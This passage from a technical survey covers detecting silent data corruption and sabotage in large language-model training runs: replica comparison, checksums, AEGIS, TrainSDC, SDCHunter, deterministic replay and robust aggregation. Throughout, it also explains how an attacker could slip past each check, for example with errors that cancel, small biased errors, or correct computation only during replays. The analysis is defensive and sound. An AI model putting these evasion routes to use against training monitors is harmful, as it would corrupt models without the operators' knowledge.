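| ZeRO stage 2 | One copy per worker, but one worker computes each part | None | None, even after averaging | None |
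| ZeRO stage 3 or full FSDP | None, except borrowed copies while a layer runs | None | None, even after averaging | None |
| Experts spread over chips | Copies only in other replicas | Copies only in other replicas | None before averaging, then copies in other replicas | None |

Gradients have no second copy before averaging under any of these methods, and almost no activations have one. Where an activation does have a second copy, both come from one chip's result, so comparing them can reveal errors in the transfer but not in the arithmetic.

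Some runs do compute activations twice, discarding them after the forward pass to save memory and recomputing them during the backward pass. AEGIS, ByteDance's monitoring system, compares the two results. Elsen and colleagues mentioned the possibility of such a comparison in 2023, but noted that recomputation was falling out of favour because it slows down training.

### An example with 2,048 GPUs

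Large runs combine these methods. Poolside's training software can use data, sharded, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism together. Here is a made-up layout of that type for 2,048 GPUs:

4 full copies × 32 sharding workers × 2 pipeline stages × 8 tensor-parallel GPUs = 2,048 GPUs

Each full copy of the model takes up 512 GPUs. The weights and optimizer state are split into 512 pieces, each stored on four GPUs. The batch is split into 128 shares (4 × 32), and 16 GPUs process each share.

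If one GPU miscalculates during the backward pass, one of the 128 contributions to the average is wrong. Averaging divides the error by 128 and puts it into all four copies, so the checksums match.

If the GPU instead misapplies the update to its piece of the weights, its result differs from those on the three GPUs that hold the same piece, and the comparison identifies the faulty GPU. Until the next comparison, the other 31 workers in its copy fetch that piece whenever they reach the layer, so a quarter of the batch runs on the wrong weights.

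If the operator uses the same GPUs for one copy with 128 sharding workers, the copy is split into 2,048 pieces, each on one GPU, and no GPU has a counterpart. Operators do this to save memory. A model with 400 billion weights needs about 12 bytes per weight to store the weight and two running averages, which is roughly 9 GB per GPU with four copies and 2.3 GB with one.

Poolside can use sharding and still compare checksums because it shards the weights within each copy and keeps several copies, although Elsen and colleagues called the combination impossible. An operator needs at least two copies to notice an error, and at least three for a majority to suggest which one is wrong.

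Some weights can have more copies than others. Poolside can set up parts of a layer, such as attention, so that all eight GPUs in a tensor-parallel group hold the same weights and divide the text among themselves. In the example, those weights would have 4 × 8 = 32 copies, while experts would still have only four.

To save time, Poolside has one GPU compute the Muon optimizer's update for an entire block of weights and send the results to the other GPUs that share the block. An error in that calculation damages the whole block in one copy of the model. If the run has four copies, comparing them catches the error because three other GPUs do the same calculation, but in a run with only one copy, no other GPU repeats it.

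### Checking what goes into the all-reduce

Directly comparing gradients before the replicas average them fails to catch earlier errors because correct gradients also differ between replicas. In the first example, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 are all correct.

An operator can check the all-reduce's arithmetic. Each replica adds up all the entries of its own gradient before the all-reduce and all the entries of the result afterwards. The total for the result should equal the mean of the replicas' totals, apart from rounding. If the gradients average 1.0 and the all-reduce returns 1.2, the totals won't match and the check will catch the error. This covers the first phase of the all-reduce, where comparing weights doesn't help. But if the third replica had already miscalculated its gradient as 1.6, the error would affect both totals equally and the check would pass.

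### Giving two replicas the same batch

Two healthy replicas that process the same text from the same weights should get the same gradient to the last bit. If the third and fourth replicas both process the text whose correct gradient is 0.8, and the third gets 1.6, comparing their gradients reveals the mismatch before the wrong value reaches the average. This comparison covers the forward and backward passes, which make up most of the computation.

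Exact matching requires bitwise determinism. Elsen and colleagues found that the overhead ranges from negligible to large, depending on the hardware and software. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference in step time of less than 0.01% at ByteDance. To make training deterministic, they had to fix the order in which chips add numbers and exchange messages, because the network software would otherwise change its method when a link slowed down or failed.

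The larger drawback is that two replicas do the work of one. With 128 workers, duplicating one worker's batch in each step would reduce the run's throughput by a little under 1%. Checking every worker once would take 64 steps, so each would go unchecked in 63 of them. The method would catch a chip that makes errors constantly, but many defective chips don't. Ma and colleagues found that on some machines errors came in bursts and most steps had none, so a defective machine could easily compute correctly on the steps when it is checked.

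Zheng and colleagues use the method only for diagnosis. When something looks wrong, they split the cluster into two halves that process the same data, and replay fewer than 100 steps. They compare checksums where one pipeline stage passes its results to the next, which adds less than 4% to the running time. With mixture-of-experts models, they can't narrow the search to an individual expert group because the software merges the experts' computation and communication into single operations.

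If the operator keeps the pairing secret, an attacker on one machine can't easily tell whether another replica is processing the same batch. An attacker who can read the data sent to both machines can tell, and can compute correctly on those steps to avoid detection. The comparison also fails if both replicas make the same error. This is unlikely with accidental faults, but someone who controls software that both replicas run can arrange it more easily.

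### Comparing statistics across replicas

The option with the least overhead is to let the replicas process different data and look for one whose results are unusual. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, propose measuring how much the replicas differ in loss, gradient size and gradient direction. They measure the gradients before the all-reduce averages them, because averaging hides these differences.

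One test used a model with a billion weights and eight accelerators. When all eight used the same random seeds, their losses and gradient sizes stayed fairly close. The differences were much larger when each accelerator used a different seed, although none of the hardware was known to be faulty and nobody was attacking the run. These measures do respond to differences between replicas, but a harmless change in settings can also make them diverge. A threshold loose enough to allow for harmless differences leaves room for an attacker.

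In the four-replica example, an attacker can shift the mean while staying within the honest gradients' range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the attacker changes the third replica's gradient from 0.8 to 1.2, it only matches the second replica's honest gradient, but the mean rises from 1.0 to 1.1. With 128 replicas, the same change would raise the mean by only about 0.003.

AEGIS avoids part of this problem by comparing a quantity that depends less on the text. It adds up the results of a matrix multiplication in two ways that should agree and records the small difference left by rounding. At the end of each step, it compares these differences across replicas and warns if one is far above the 90th percentile, for example a million times higher.

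This comparison produced 21 warnings during the ByteDance deployment. Lei and colleagues traced 11 of them to GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from one suspicious GPU over a month, although offline diagnostic tools could not reproduce its fault. Three came from different GPUs while a model was warming up, and were probably false alarms. The warnings were therefore quite reliable for accidental faults. The comparison cannot detect tampered inputs if the machine computes the gradient from them correctly, because the two sums still agree. It also needs most replicas to be healthy, since the 90th percentile becomes unreliable once more than about a tenth are corrupted.

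*TrainSDC* measures how much each layer's contribution changes the overall size of the numbers passing through the model. It compares each GPU with the median of the others, so that a faulty GPU can't shift its own reference. *TrainSDC* tested several thresholds on a small Llama model, using six GPUs. The strictest threshold caught all 96 errors injected for this test, but gave false alarms on 33 of 200 clean steps. A threshold 50% higher gave only three false alarms, but caught just 17 of the 48 errors that altered ten numbers. A threshold three times the original caught the same number. This suggests that the missed errors were well within the normal differences between GPUs. On the smaller Qwen3 model, the check caught only 7 of the 48 smallest errors at every threshold.

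This comparison can miss the most harmful errors. In the developers' experiments on two small models, errors in the queries and keys did the most lasting damage of any in the forward pass. Queries and keys are the numbers that determine which earlier words the model draws on when it processes a word. Errors in them caused only a modest jump in the loss at the time and barely changed the sizes that the comparison measures, but left the final loss further from normal than errors that had caused much bigger jumps.

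TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice on the same GPU and compares short checksums of the results. This assumes that a passing fault won't corrupt both computations in the same way. The assumption is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who controls the GPU's software can corrupt both identically.

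## Checksums on the arithmetic during training

Comparing replicas misses most errors in the forward and backward passes because nothing else computes the same numbers. Checksums on the arithmetic avoid this problem by testing each result against a relationship that every correct result must satisfy. The test takes far less computation than repeating the calculation, and the chip can run it during training. The technique, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, suits training well because most of the work is matrix multiplication, which has a relationship that is easy to test.

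### Checking a product by its row sums

A matrix is a table of numbers. To get one entry of the product C = AB, a chip takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. B is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged, so the correct C is the same as A.

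Let 1 be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by 1 gives the list of its row sums, so C1 = (3, 7). The chip can get the same list without using C. It computes B1 = (1, 1), then multiplies A by that to get A(B1) = (1 + 2, 3 + 4) = (3, 7). If a fault turns the 4 in C into a 5, C's row sums become (3, 8) and the two lists disagree.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. Computing A(B1) takes about 17 million, and the rest of the check is addition.

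Huang and Abraham introduced the idea in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984) for arrays of processors sharing one calculation. They used both row and column sums, so a single wrong entry causes a mismatch in one row and one column, and the entry to correct is where the two cross. They assumed that at most one processor was faulty at a time. They had processors in one row of the array add up the results of another row, because a faulty processor checking its own work could make a second error that hid the first.

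When one processor does everything, that protection is gone, but Huang and Abraham calculated that the sums would still catch more than 99.999% of errors in a 20-by-20 matrix. They assumed random errors, which rarely cancel out.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose the chip returns [[2, 1], [3, 4]] instead of [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. The row sums are still 3 and 7, so the check passes. Column sums would catch this error, since they are 5 and 5 instead of 4 and 6. But [[2, 1], [2, 5]] has the right row and column sums even though every entry is wrong.

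Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) point out in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* that infinitely many wrong products pass both tests. A product with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries but only 8,192 row and column sums, so the sums can't determine the entries. Accidental errors can occasionally pass too. Memory faults sometimes swap two columns, which leaves every row sum unchanged, and Ji and colleagues give an example where the column sums match as well.

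Most accidental errors are unlikely to cancel out. But an attacker who knows that the operator checks row sums can introduce errors of any size, as long as the errors in each row add up to zero.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a remedy in 1977. Instead of a column of ones, the checker uses a column r whose entries are 0 or 1, chosen by coin toss, and compares Cr with A(Br). Cr is then the sum of a random selection of C's columns. For the wrong result [[2, 1], [3, 4]], the four possible columns r give the following values.

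| r | Cr, from the wrong result | A(Br), the correct value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 7) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | Caught |
| (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 4) | Caught |

The check catches the error half the time, and it catches any wrong product at least that often. Once the coin tosses for all the other columns are fixed, including a wrong entry's column changes the total error in that entry's row. At most one of the two choices, including the column or leaving it out, can therefore make that total zero. With k independent trials, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is below one in a million after 20 trials. In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes.

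### What the random check needs

The attacker must not know r when producing C. If they know that r will be (1, 0), for example, they can change the second column of C undetected. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing (2026)*, which deals with private computation on untrusted GPUs, sets out a safe order. The checker fixes the exact contents of A and B and freezes the claimed C before it draws the secret random columns. It then passes on only the frozen copy that it tested, so an attacker cannot substitute a different C after the test.

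The checker also has to be out of the attacker's reach. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) assumed that the GPU might be malicious, so they kept r and the test inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated from the machine's other software. They used it to run trained image-recognition networks. They drew the entries of r from a larger range of numbers than 0 and 1. If each entry can take S values, the chance of missing an error in one trial is at most 1/S. They could reuse one secret r many times because the chance of a miss grows at most in proportion to the number of uses.

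Some of Slalom's savings in computation don't carry over to training. A trained network's weights are fixed, so Tramèr and Boneh could multiply them by r once and keep the result. In training the weights change at every step, so the checker would have to redo that multiplication each time. The check would still save some computation, because training multiplies each weight matrix by the data for thousands of tokens at once. It saves nothing when the data is a single column, according to *Maverick* (2026), which describes a system for checking calculations that a language model's operator hands to other machines.

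Like any check on the arithmetic, this one also passes tampered inputs that the chip multiplies correctly.

### Rounding and the room it leaves

Chips round their results, so the two sides of the check rarely agree exactly. Operators set a tolerance, the largest difference that the check accepts as rounding. Huang and Abraham already allowed for a small tolerance. Large runs do most of their multiplication in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 rounds to 1. The older 32-bit format, float32, keeps about seven digits and needs a much smaller tolerance.

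The textbook tolerance is K × u, where K is the number of products added together for each entry and u is the relative size of a rounding error. The theory behind it holds only when K × u is at most 0.01. With K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 in float32 but about 32 in bfloat16, so the theory doesn't apply there. Ma and colleagues had this problem when they tried checksums on their faulty machines. In bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines. In float32, it failed to flag 14 of the 15 faulty ones, probably because the real errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

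Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences instead of relying on the theory. He ran 20,000 correct bfloat16 multiplications on one GPU to set a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the products. The row sums caught 304 of 400 errors that flipped one bit of an entry's exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale. That is 76%, below the 90% target he had set in advance. The check caught none of 600 errors in the lowest three bits, even when four bits flipped at once, although each of these errors changed an entry by 0.4% to 3%.

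Khosla's study is a single-author preprint that used random matrices and one older GPU model. The exact rates may not carry over to a training run, but the figures give a sense of scale. The entries in his products were typically about 21 in size, and his tolerance works out to a change of about 13 in a row's sum. Ordinary rounding usually shifts the sum by one or two, so an error half the typical size of an entry would usually pass.

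Lowering the tolerance helps only up to a point, because clusters do so many multiplications that even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent alarms. If 10,000 GPUs each check 1,000 multiplications per step, one false alarm per million checks means ten false alarms per step.

A secret random column stops an attacker from hiding large errors by making them cancel, but small errors can still pass. Ji and colleagues calculated how often an error passes a check with a tolerance when the entries of r are drawn from a bell curve. If the error is in a single row, the chance depends on its size relative to the tolerance. An error ten times the tolerance passes about 8% of the time, so three trials would almost certainly catch it. An error equal to the tolerance passes about 68% of the time, and ten trials would still catch it 98% of the time. But an error a tenth of the tolerance passes practically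 every time, however many trials the checker runs.

Such small errors could still matter because an attacker can push them all in the same direction, whereas rounding errors partly cancel. After 10,000 steps, random errors of equal size add up to about 100 times a single error, while errors in the same direction add up to 10,000 times a single error. None of these studies measured how such a bias would affect a model during training.

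A check can avoid needing a tolerance by using whole numbers. Tramèr and Boneh converted weights and inputs to integers and did the arithmetic modulo a prime number just below 2²⁴, so the two sides of the check had to agree exactly. This lowered the accuracy of their networks by less than half a percentage point, but those networks were already trained, whereas large training runs use floating-point numbers such as bfloat16. For floating-point work, *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation, based on rounding theory and measured errors. It also tests attacks on the scheme and describes it as robust. Tighter tolerances leave an attacker less room to alter results undetected, but they always leave some.

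### How AEGIS makes checksums work in training

AEGIS, the monitoring system that found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours, combines several of these checks. Lei and colleagues from Tsinghua University and ByteDance presented it at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026. It improves the row-sum check mainly by using numbers that the GPU normally throws away.

When a GPU multiplies matrices in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, it adds up the products in float32 registers called accumulators and rounds each total to bfloat16 only when it stores the result. That last step causes most of the rounding error in the check. AEGIS adds up the rows from the accumulators, before the rounding. This requires changing the multiplication program, which many operators can't do. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product (2026)*, a proposal for repairing wrong products, notes that most of the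 multiplications in training run in closed libraries from the hardware vendor.

Lei and colleagues tested the difference by adding errors of known size to calculations during training. They measured the errors against the checksum difference that rounding typically causes in float32, and repeated each test 100 times.

| Size of the error, relative to the typical float32 difference | Caught with bfloat16 sums | Caught with float32 sums |
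|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

An error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for bfloat16 sums to catch it as reliably as float32 sums did. In production, float32 sums caught every incident that AEGIS confirmed through checksums, and bfloat16 sums caught none.

AEGIS also has a check that needs less computation for attention, the part of the model that decides how much each word draws on the others. Attention uses a matrix of weights, P. During the backward pass, the chip calculates dV = PᵀdO, where dO and dV are gradients and Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Each row of P adds up to 1, so the column sums of dV must equal those of dO.

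For example, if P = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.4, 0.6]] and dO = (2, 1), then dV = (1.8, 1.2), and both add up to 3. If a fault changes the 0.3 to 0.5, dV becomes (1.8, 1.6), which adds up to 3.4. This comparison also covers several earlier calculations, because the chip rebuilds P during the backward pass using a normalising value saved from the forward pass. An error in either pass generally means that the rows of P no longer add up to 1.

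The remaining checks compare results that training already computes twice, namely recomputed activations and P, which is rebuilt in FlashAttention, a widely used attention program. AEGIS reduces each result to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprints from the two passes. It computes the fingerprint by XORing the result's entries, which records whether the number of 1s in each bit position is odd or even. With deterministic software, the two results should match to the last bit, so these checks need no tolerance. In one case, a bit of a saved number flipped in a GPU's memory and the error-correcting codes did not detect it, but the fingerprints differed.

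### Confirming an alarm

A fingerprint mismatch is enough to confirm an error, but a checksum alarm might be only rounding, so AEGIS checks it by recomputing. It saves the row with the largest discrepancy and the inputs needed to recompute it, and training continues. Later, while the GPU is waiting for data from a neighbouring pipeline stage, AEGIS repeats the calculation for that row and compares the results bit by bit. It also reserves a little time at the end of each step for replays that did not fit into these gaps.

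After an alarm, AEGIS raises the tolerance, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again once a series of checks passes without another alarm. To save time, AEGIS applies the checksums to only a random sample of the multiplications, which kept the slowdown below 1% in production.

Fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents and checksums found the other 6. Lei and colleagues say this is because fingerprints cover more kinds of operation, including the normalisation steps between layers, and because the checksums ran on only a sample. Still, no single method caught all eight faulty machines that AEGIS flagged in the team's retest.

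AEGIS does not cover some lighter operations, such as those that treat each number separately outside the model's main layers. The team looked for missed faults by repeating whole training tasks and investigating unexplained failures, and the one extra faulty GPU they found had made its error in one of these operations. AEGIS has two checksum settings, and the one that uses only row sums does not fully cover the multiplication that produces the weights' gradients, which is the last large calculation before the all-reduce. The other setting covers it by adding column sums, which takes more compute.

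### How AEGIS would fare against an attacker

These checks are much harder to evade than scheduled tests because they run on the training calculations themselves, so an attacker can't wait for a test to end. An attacker who tampered with a chip would probably be caught if its errors were frequent, unless they could make the errors cancel or keep them very small. Random sampling also helps. If AEGIS checked 1% of multiplications, an attacker who corrupted 500 of them and couldn't predict the sample would escape sampling less than 1% of the time.

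An attacker who knows the design has more options, because the sampling is the only secret part of the checks. The row sums use a column of ones, so errors that cancel within a row pass. The attention check passes for any P whose rows add up to 1. In the example, replacing the first row (0.7, 0.3) with (0.5, 0.5) changes dV to (1.4, 1.6), which still adds up to 3. A wrong P can also pass by accident. If the queries and keys are already wrong when they reach the attention step, the chip builds a consistent but wrong P in both passes. *TrainSDC* found that errors in the queries and keys did the most lasting damage of any in the forward pass.

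XOR fingerprints have the same weakness, since flipping the same bit in two entries leaves the fingerprint unchanged. TrainSDC adds a second fingerprint that mixes in each entry's position, which makes accidental cancellation less likely. But anyone who knows the formula can still look for changes that cancel. A fingerprint that depends on a secret key would prevent this, as would a secret random column for the checksums, if the attacker couldn't read either secret from the GPU's memory.

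Repeating a calculation on the same chip works for accidental faults because they are usually erratic. All the faults that Lei and colleagues observed were intermittent, so a second attempt would usually come out right. But a hardware Trojan that responds to particular input values would respond the same way both times, since the inputs are the same. A checksum might still raise an alarm, but the replay would reproduce the wrong result exactly, the fingerprints would match, and the system would dismiss the alarm as rounding. Running the replay on a different chip would fix this, but it would require moving the inputs between machines.

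An attacker who can influence the rounding differences could also exploit an adjustable tolerance by causing false alarms to raise the tolerance. Each false alarm leads to a replay, so a sudden increase in replays that find nothing wrong would be worth investigating.

None of these changes helps if the attacker controls the software on the GPU, because they can fake a match, as they can when replicas compare weights. Huang and Abraham avoided a similar problem with faulty processors by having other processors do the adding. A training cluster could do the equivalent with a checker on separate hardware that receives the inputs and the claimed result, then chooses its random column.

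Finally, AEGIS replays only the calculations whose checksums exceed the tolerance, so its exact, bit-by-bit comparison never covers an error small enough to pass the checksum test. An operator could close this gap by also replaying some calculations that raised no alarm.

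## Replaying a computation to find the wrong result

Checksums on the arithmetic let small errors through because they have to allow for rounding. Replay can catch these errors by running a past computation again from the same inputs and comparing the results. If healthy chips give exactly the same bits every time, any difference is evidence of an error, however small. Ordinary training doesn't give identical bits, so engineers have to change both the software and the network settings to make its results repeat exactly.

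### Getting the same bits twice

Training usually lacks this property, called bitwise determinism, mainly because GPUs round after every addition and the order of the additions can change from run to run. In float32, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. As a result, (100 million + 1) − 100 million gives 0, while (100 million − 100 million) + 1 gives 1. The differences in real training are usually tiny, but they make two healthy runs slowly drift apart.

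To prevent this, engineers fix the random seeds, so that a repeated run reads the same text in the same order and makes the same random choices inside the model. They also need deterministic kernels, which are GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues rewrote some kernels because the results depended on which thread finished first. The machines also have to combine their gradients in a fixed order.

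Replay must also start from the complete state of the run, which includes more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning by an outside company. Each checkpoint includes the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data. Leaving any of these out can change later training steps, even if the saved weights look right. With the full state, the system reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

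A replay can't distinguish corruption from rounding differences unless the computation is deterministic. Zheng and colleagues compared the loss from a run on 64 healthy GPUs with the losses from a 64-GPU run on defective hardware and a run on 128 healthy GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs changed the loss more than the defective hardware did, so an engineer looking only at the loss would have suspected the wrong run. ByteDance keeps its deterministic settings on during normal training so that a replay uses the same kernels and message order as the original. Zheng and colleagues report that this cut debugging time by 70%.

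### Searching for one bad machine

Adept switched to deterministic training after a run produced a "not a number" (NaN) value. The engineers had restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and a NaN appeared again at a different step. That suggested a hardware fault but didn't prove it, because ordinary runs differ even without one. In deterministic mode, the runs matched exactly until the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. Then the loss in one run became slightly different from the loss in all the others, with no NaN. This was the first sign to Elsen and colleagues that their hardware could also go wrong silently.

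To find the faulty machine, they ran the same deterministic job separately on every machine, and one gave a different result within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, training ran for weeks without trouble. In their experience, a faulty machine usually makes an error within 1,000 seconds and almost never takes longer than 10,000. These times may partly reflect how long they were willing to wait, since a machine that makes one error a month would have passed the test.

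Meta built a similar tool. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that was interrupted 37 times by numerical errors, including silent corruption. The engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. Their tool trains a model on a single server, saves a checkpoint after a fixed number of steps and looks for servers whose checkpoints differ from the rest.

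To make these jobs deterministic, Meta turned off an optimised way of computing attention, so the test may miss faults that only the optimised version triggers. Such faults exist, since the first wrong result came from FlashAttention, an optimised method, on 3 of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied. A job on one server also doesn't use the links between servers, so *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* pairs deterministic jobs on single machines with a separate replay for faults that involve several machines.

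### How SDCHunter narrows the search

SDCHunter, ByteDance's diagnosis system, starts its replay when something looks abnormal, such as a crash or a loss that falls more slowly than expected. It searches for the first wrong intermediate result in two phases, because checking each result in turn is slow. When Zheng and colleagues took a checksum after every kernel, the running time increased by 684%.

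Phase 1 starts from a recent checkpoint and compares two halves of the cluster. Suppose the cluster holds eight copies of the model, with copies 1 to 4 in one half and copies 5 to 8 in the other. Copies 1 and 5 process the same share of the batch. If their hashes (a kind of checksum) agree after pipeline stages 1 and 2 but differ after stage 3, the error arose in stage 3 of one of the two copies.

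To find out which of the two copies is wrong, SDCHunter repeats the work on spare healthy machines and compares all three results. The operators then take the suspect copy's machines out of the job and restart from the latest verified checkpoint. Training usually resumes within an hour.

Phase 2 runs outside the training job. SDCHunter replays the faulty step on both the suspect machines and a healthy group, then compares every intermediate result layer by layer. The first mismatch points to a specific kernel and GPU. To confirm the defect, the engineers replay the recorded work on that GPU until the error recurs.

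SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents and identified 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They also report that it detected 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but that figure means little if these are the same 40, as seems likely. Their experiment with artificial faults, in which SDCHunter detected 91%, is more informative.

Some of these GPUs repeated their errors only once in a hundred million replays, but phase 1 replays fewer than 100 steps. If a fault occurs at random in an average of one step out of 100, a 100-step replay has about a 63% chance of including an error, and the chance is far lower for rarer faults. A short replay therefore works best for faults that are frequent or triggered by particular inputs.

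### Repeating a suspicious step at once

According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums of each chip's intermediate results. This usually identified a faulty chip within a few minutes. On earlier runs, engineers could need many hours to find a faulty machine, and they then had to redo many steps that might be corrupt.

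Google replayed about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption, so about one step in 6,700 was found to be corrupted. The other replays were false alarms, which Google could tolerate because each replay repeats only one step. An alarm this sensitive leaves an attacker less room than one triggered only by obvious errors.

NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine*, a documentation page for the company's Megatron Core training software, explains how the software checks a result that looks wrong. It first repeats the step on the same GPU. If the answer changes, it classifies the problem as a transient error. If the answer stays the same, it saves a checkpoint and repeats the step on a different GPU. A different answer there means the original GPU has a persistent error, while the same answer means the result was correct.

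This procedure doesn't need bitwise determinism, because the operator can set a tolerance for the comparison, such as 0.1% in NVIDIA's example. It can repeat only the current step, so it can't trace an error that happened in an earlier step and shows up later.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, propose recomputing the last step whenever an update to the weights looks harmful. Their method, developed at TU Berlin, tracks R, the typical size of the update in whichever part of the model is changing most. In the early part of training, it measures μ, the average change in R from one step to the next. It then raises an alarm when

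|R now − R one step ago| > μ / (α × √ΔG)

where ΔG is how much the size of the gradient has grown since the previous step and α, the sensitivity, is 0.05 in their main experiments. If the gradient's size has grown by 4, for example, R has to change by more than ten times the average to trigger an alarm. An infinite or undefined gradient always triggers one.

They tested this on a single GPU with models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, training each for 10,000 steps. About once every 100 steps, they started flipping a bit in the backward pass's matrix multiplications and kept doing so for one to five steps. They chose the two kernels where such errors did the most harm. The table shows the final loss on test text, where lower is better.

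| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults with recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Recomputation removed the damage, and detection slowed training by about 1%. Without recomputation, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. But the experimenters switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second attempt was always correct. They acknowledge that a fault could recur in practice. A GPU that repeats its error every time, like some of those at ByteDance, would produce the same wrong result in both attempts.

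### Replay against an attacker who expects it

SDCHunter, Google's system, Megatron Core and the TU Berlin method replay a computation only after something looks wrong, so the operator never replays an attacker's corruption if it raises no alarm. Google ran 99.75% of the steps for Gemini 2.5 without repeating them. The TU Berlin formula misses corruption that doesn't increase the gradient's size, because ΔG is then zero and the threshold becomes infinite. Even accidental errors often fail to trigger a replay. In *TrainSDC*'s experiments, the alarms missed 29% of all errors injected into the forward pass of the Llama model and 37% of those in Qwen3.

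An operator can replay some work routinely, without waiting for an alarm. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this between training steps. It takes one layer, sends the same inputs to GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas, and compares hashes of the results. If most of the hashes match, it flags any GPU with a different hash as suspect. It can also repeat the test with the inputs multiplied by 0.1 and by 10, since some faults appear only in certain ranges of values. Wang estimates that testing one layer every 20 steps adds 0.3% overhead for a 50-layer model.

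But SCOUT compares the replays only with one another, not with what the GPUs computed during the training step. An attacker who can tell a replay from real training can corrupt the training and compute correctly in the replay. SCOUT also uses clean replays to certify checkpoints as safe to restart from, so it would certify corrupted checkpoints too. Wang notes that the method assumes a healthy majority and doesn't protect against machines that behave arbitrarily.

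To check the original result, the operator needs a record of it. In ReplayAudit, the company doing the training records a hash of every step and saves full checkpoints at intervals. It must commit to these records before it learns which steps the auditor will check. The auditor then repeats those steps independently and compares the results with the records. If the original result was wrong, it won't match, even if the error never happens again. Xia and colleagues' prototype rejected a false update size in a random audit, and false losses and skipped updates in targeted checks.

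The replay also has to include the step where the corruption happened. Xia and colleagues point out that the steps after a corruption may all be correct calculations from a wrong starting point. If someone corrupts step 500 and the replay starts from a checkpoint saved at step 600, the replay will match the original run bit for bit. SDCHunter has the same limitation. If the checkpoint it loads is already corrupt, both halves of the cluster start from the same wrong weights and produce matching results. Finding slow corruption by replay therefore requires old checkpoints and the records of the steps between them.

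If a replay does include step 500 and its answer differs from the recorded one, then something went wrong in the original run, provided the software is deterministic and the inputs are the same. An ordinary software bug is unlikely to be the cause, because it would probably produce the same wrong answer again. But the mismatch would look the same whether it came from a passing hardware fault or from a saboteur who has since stopped.

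If the operator has stored checksums of what every chip received and sent, the first mismatch shows where the wrong number entered the calculation, even when the error doesn't recur. At best this identifies the chip, but it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with it. Megatron Core would label an error that doesn't recur as transient, which an engineer could easily take to mean an ordinary fault.

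Replaying a step on the same machine can miss tampering, as AEGIS's replays can, because a tampered chip or altered software can repeat the error. Repeating the step on a different GPU, as NVIDIA's procedure does, reveals a fault confined to one chip. But if both GPUs load the same altered software, they give the same wrong answer, and the procedure classifies it as correct.

A replay is a more independent check if it uses separate software as well as separate hardware. But different kinds of chip often round differently, so the comparison again needs a tolerance. Xia and colleagues cite a system called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. A checker like this could compare every bit without running the cluster's own GPU kernels, but an ordinary processor is far too slow to repeat more than a small part of a large run.

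## Replacing the average: robust aggregation and the attacks that pass it

Checksums and replays are meant to find wrong results. Robust aggregation assumes that some machines will send false results and combines the gradients in a way meant to limit the harm.

Researchers call such a machine a Byzantine worker, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. In most of the experiments, a worker is a single process rather than a group of chips. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule whose result a few bad gradients can't move far. Much of this work concerns federated learning, in which many companies or phones train one model on their own data and send updates to a central server.

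### One bad gradient can control the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine worker can set a plain average to any value. If there are N workers and the bad one wants the average to be U, it sends

N × U − (the sum of the other gradients)

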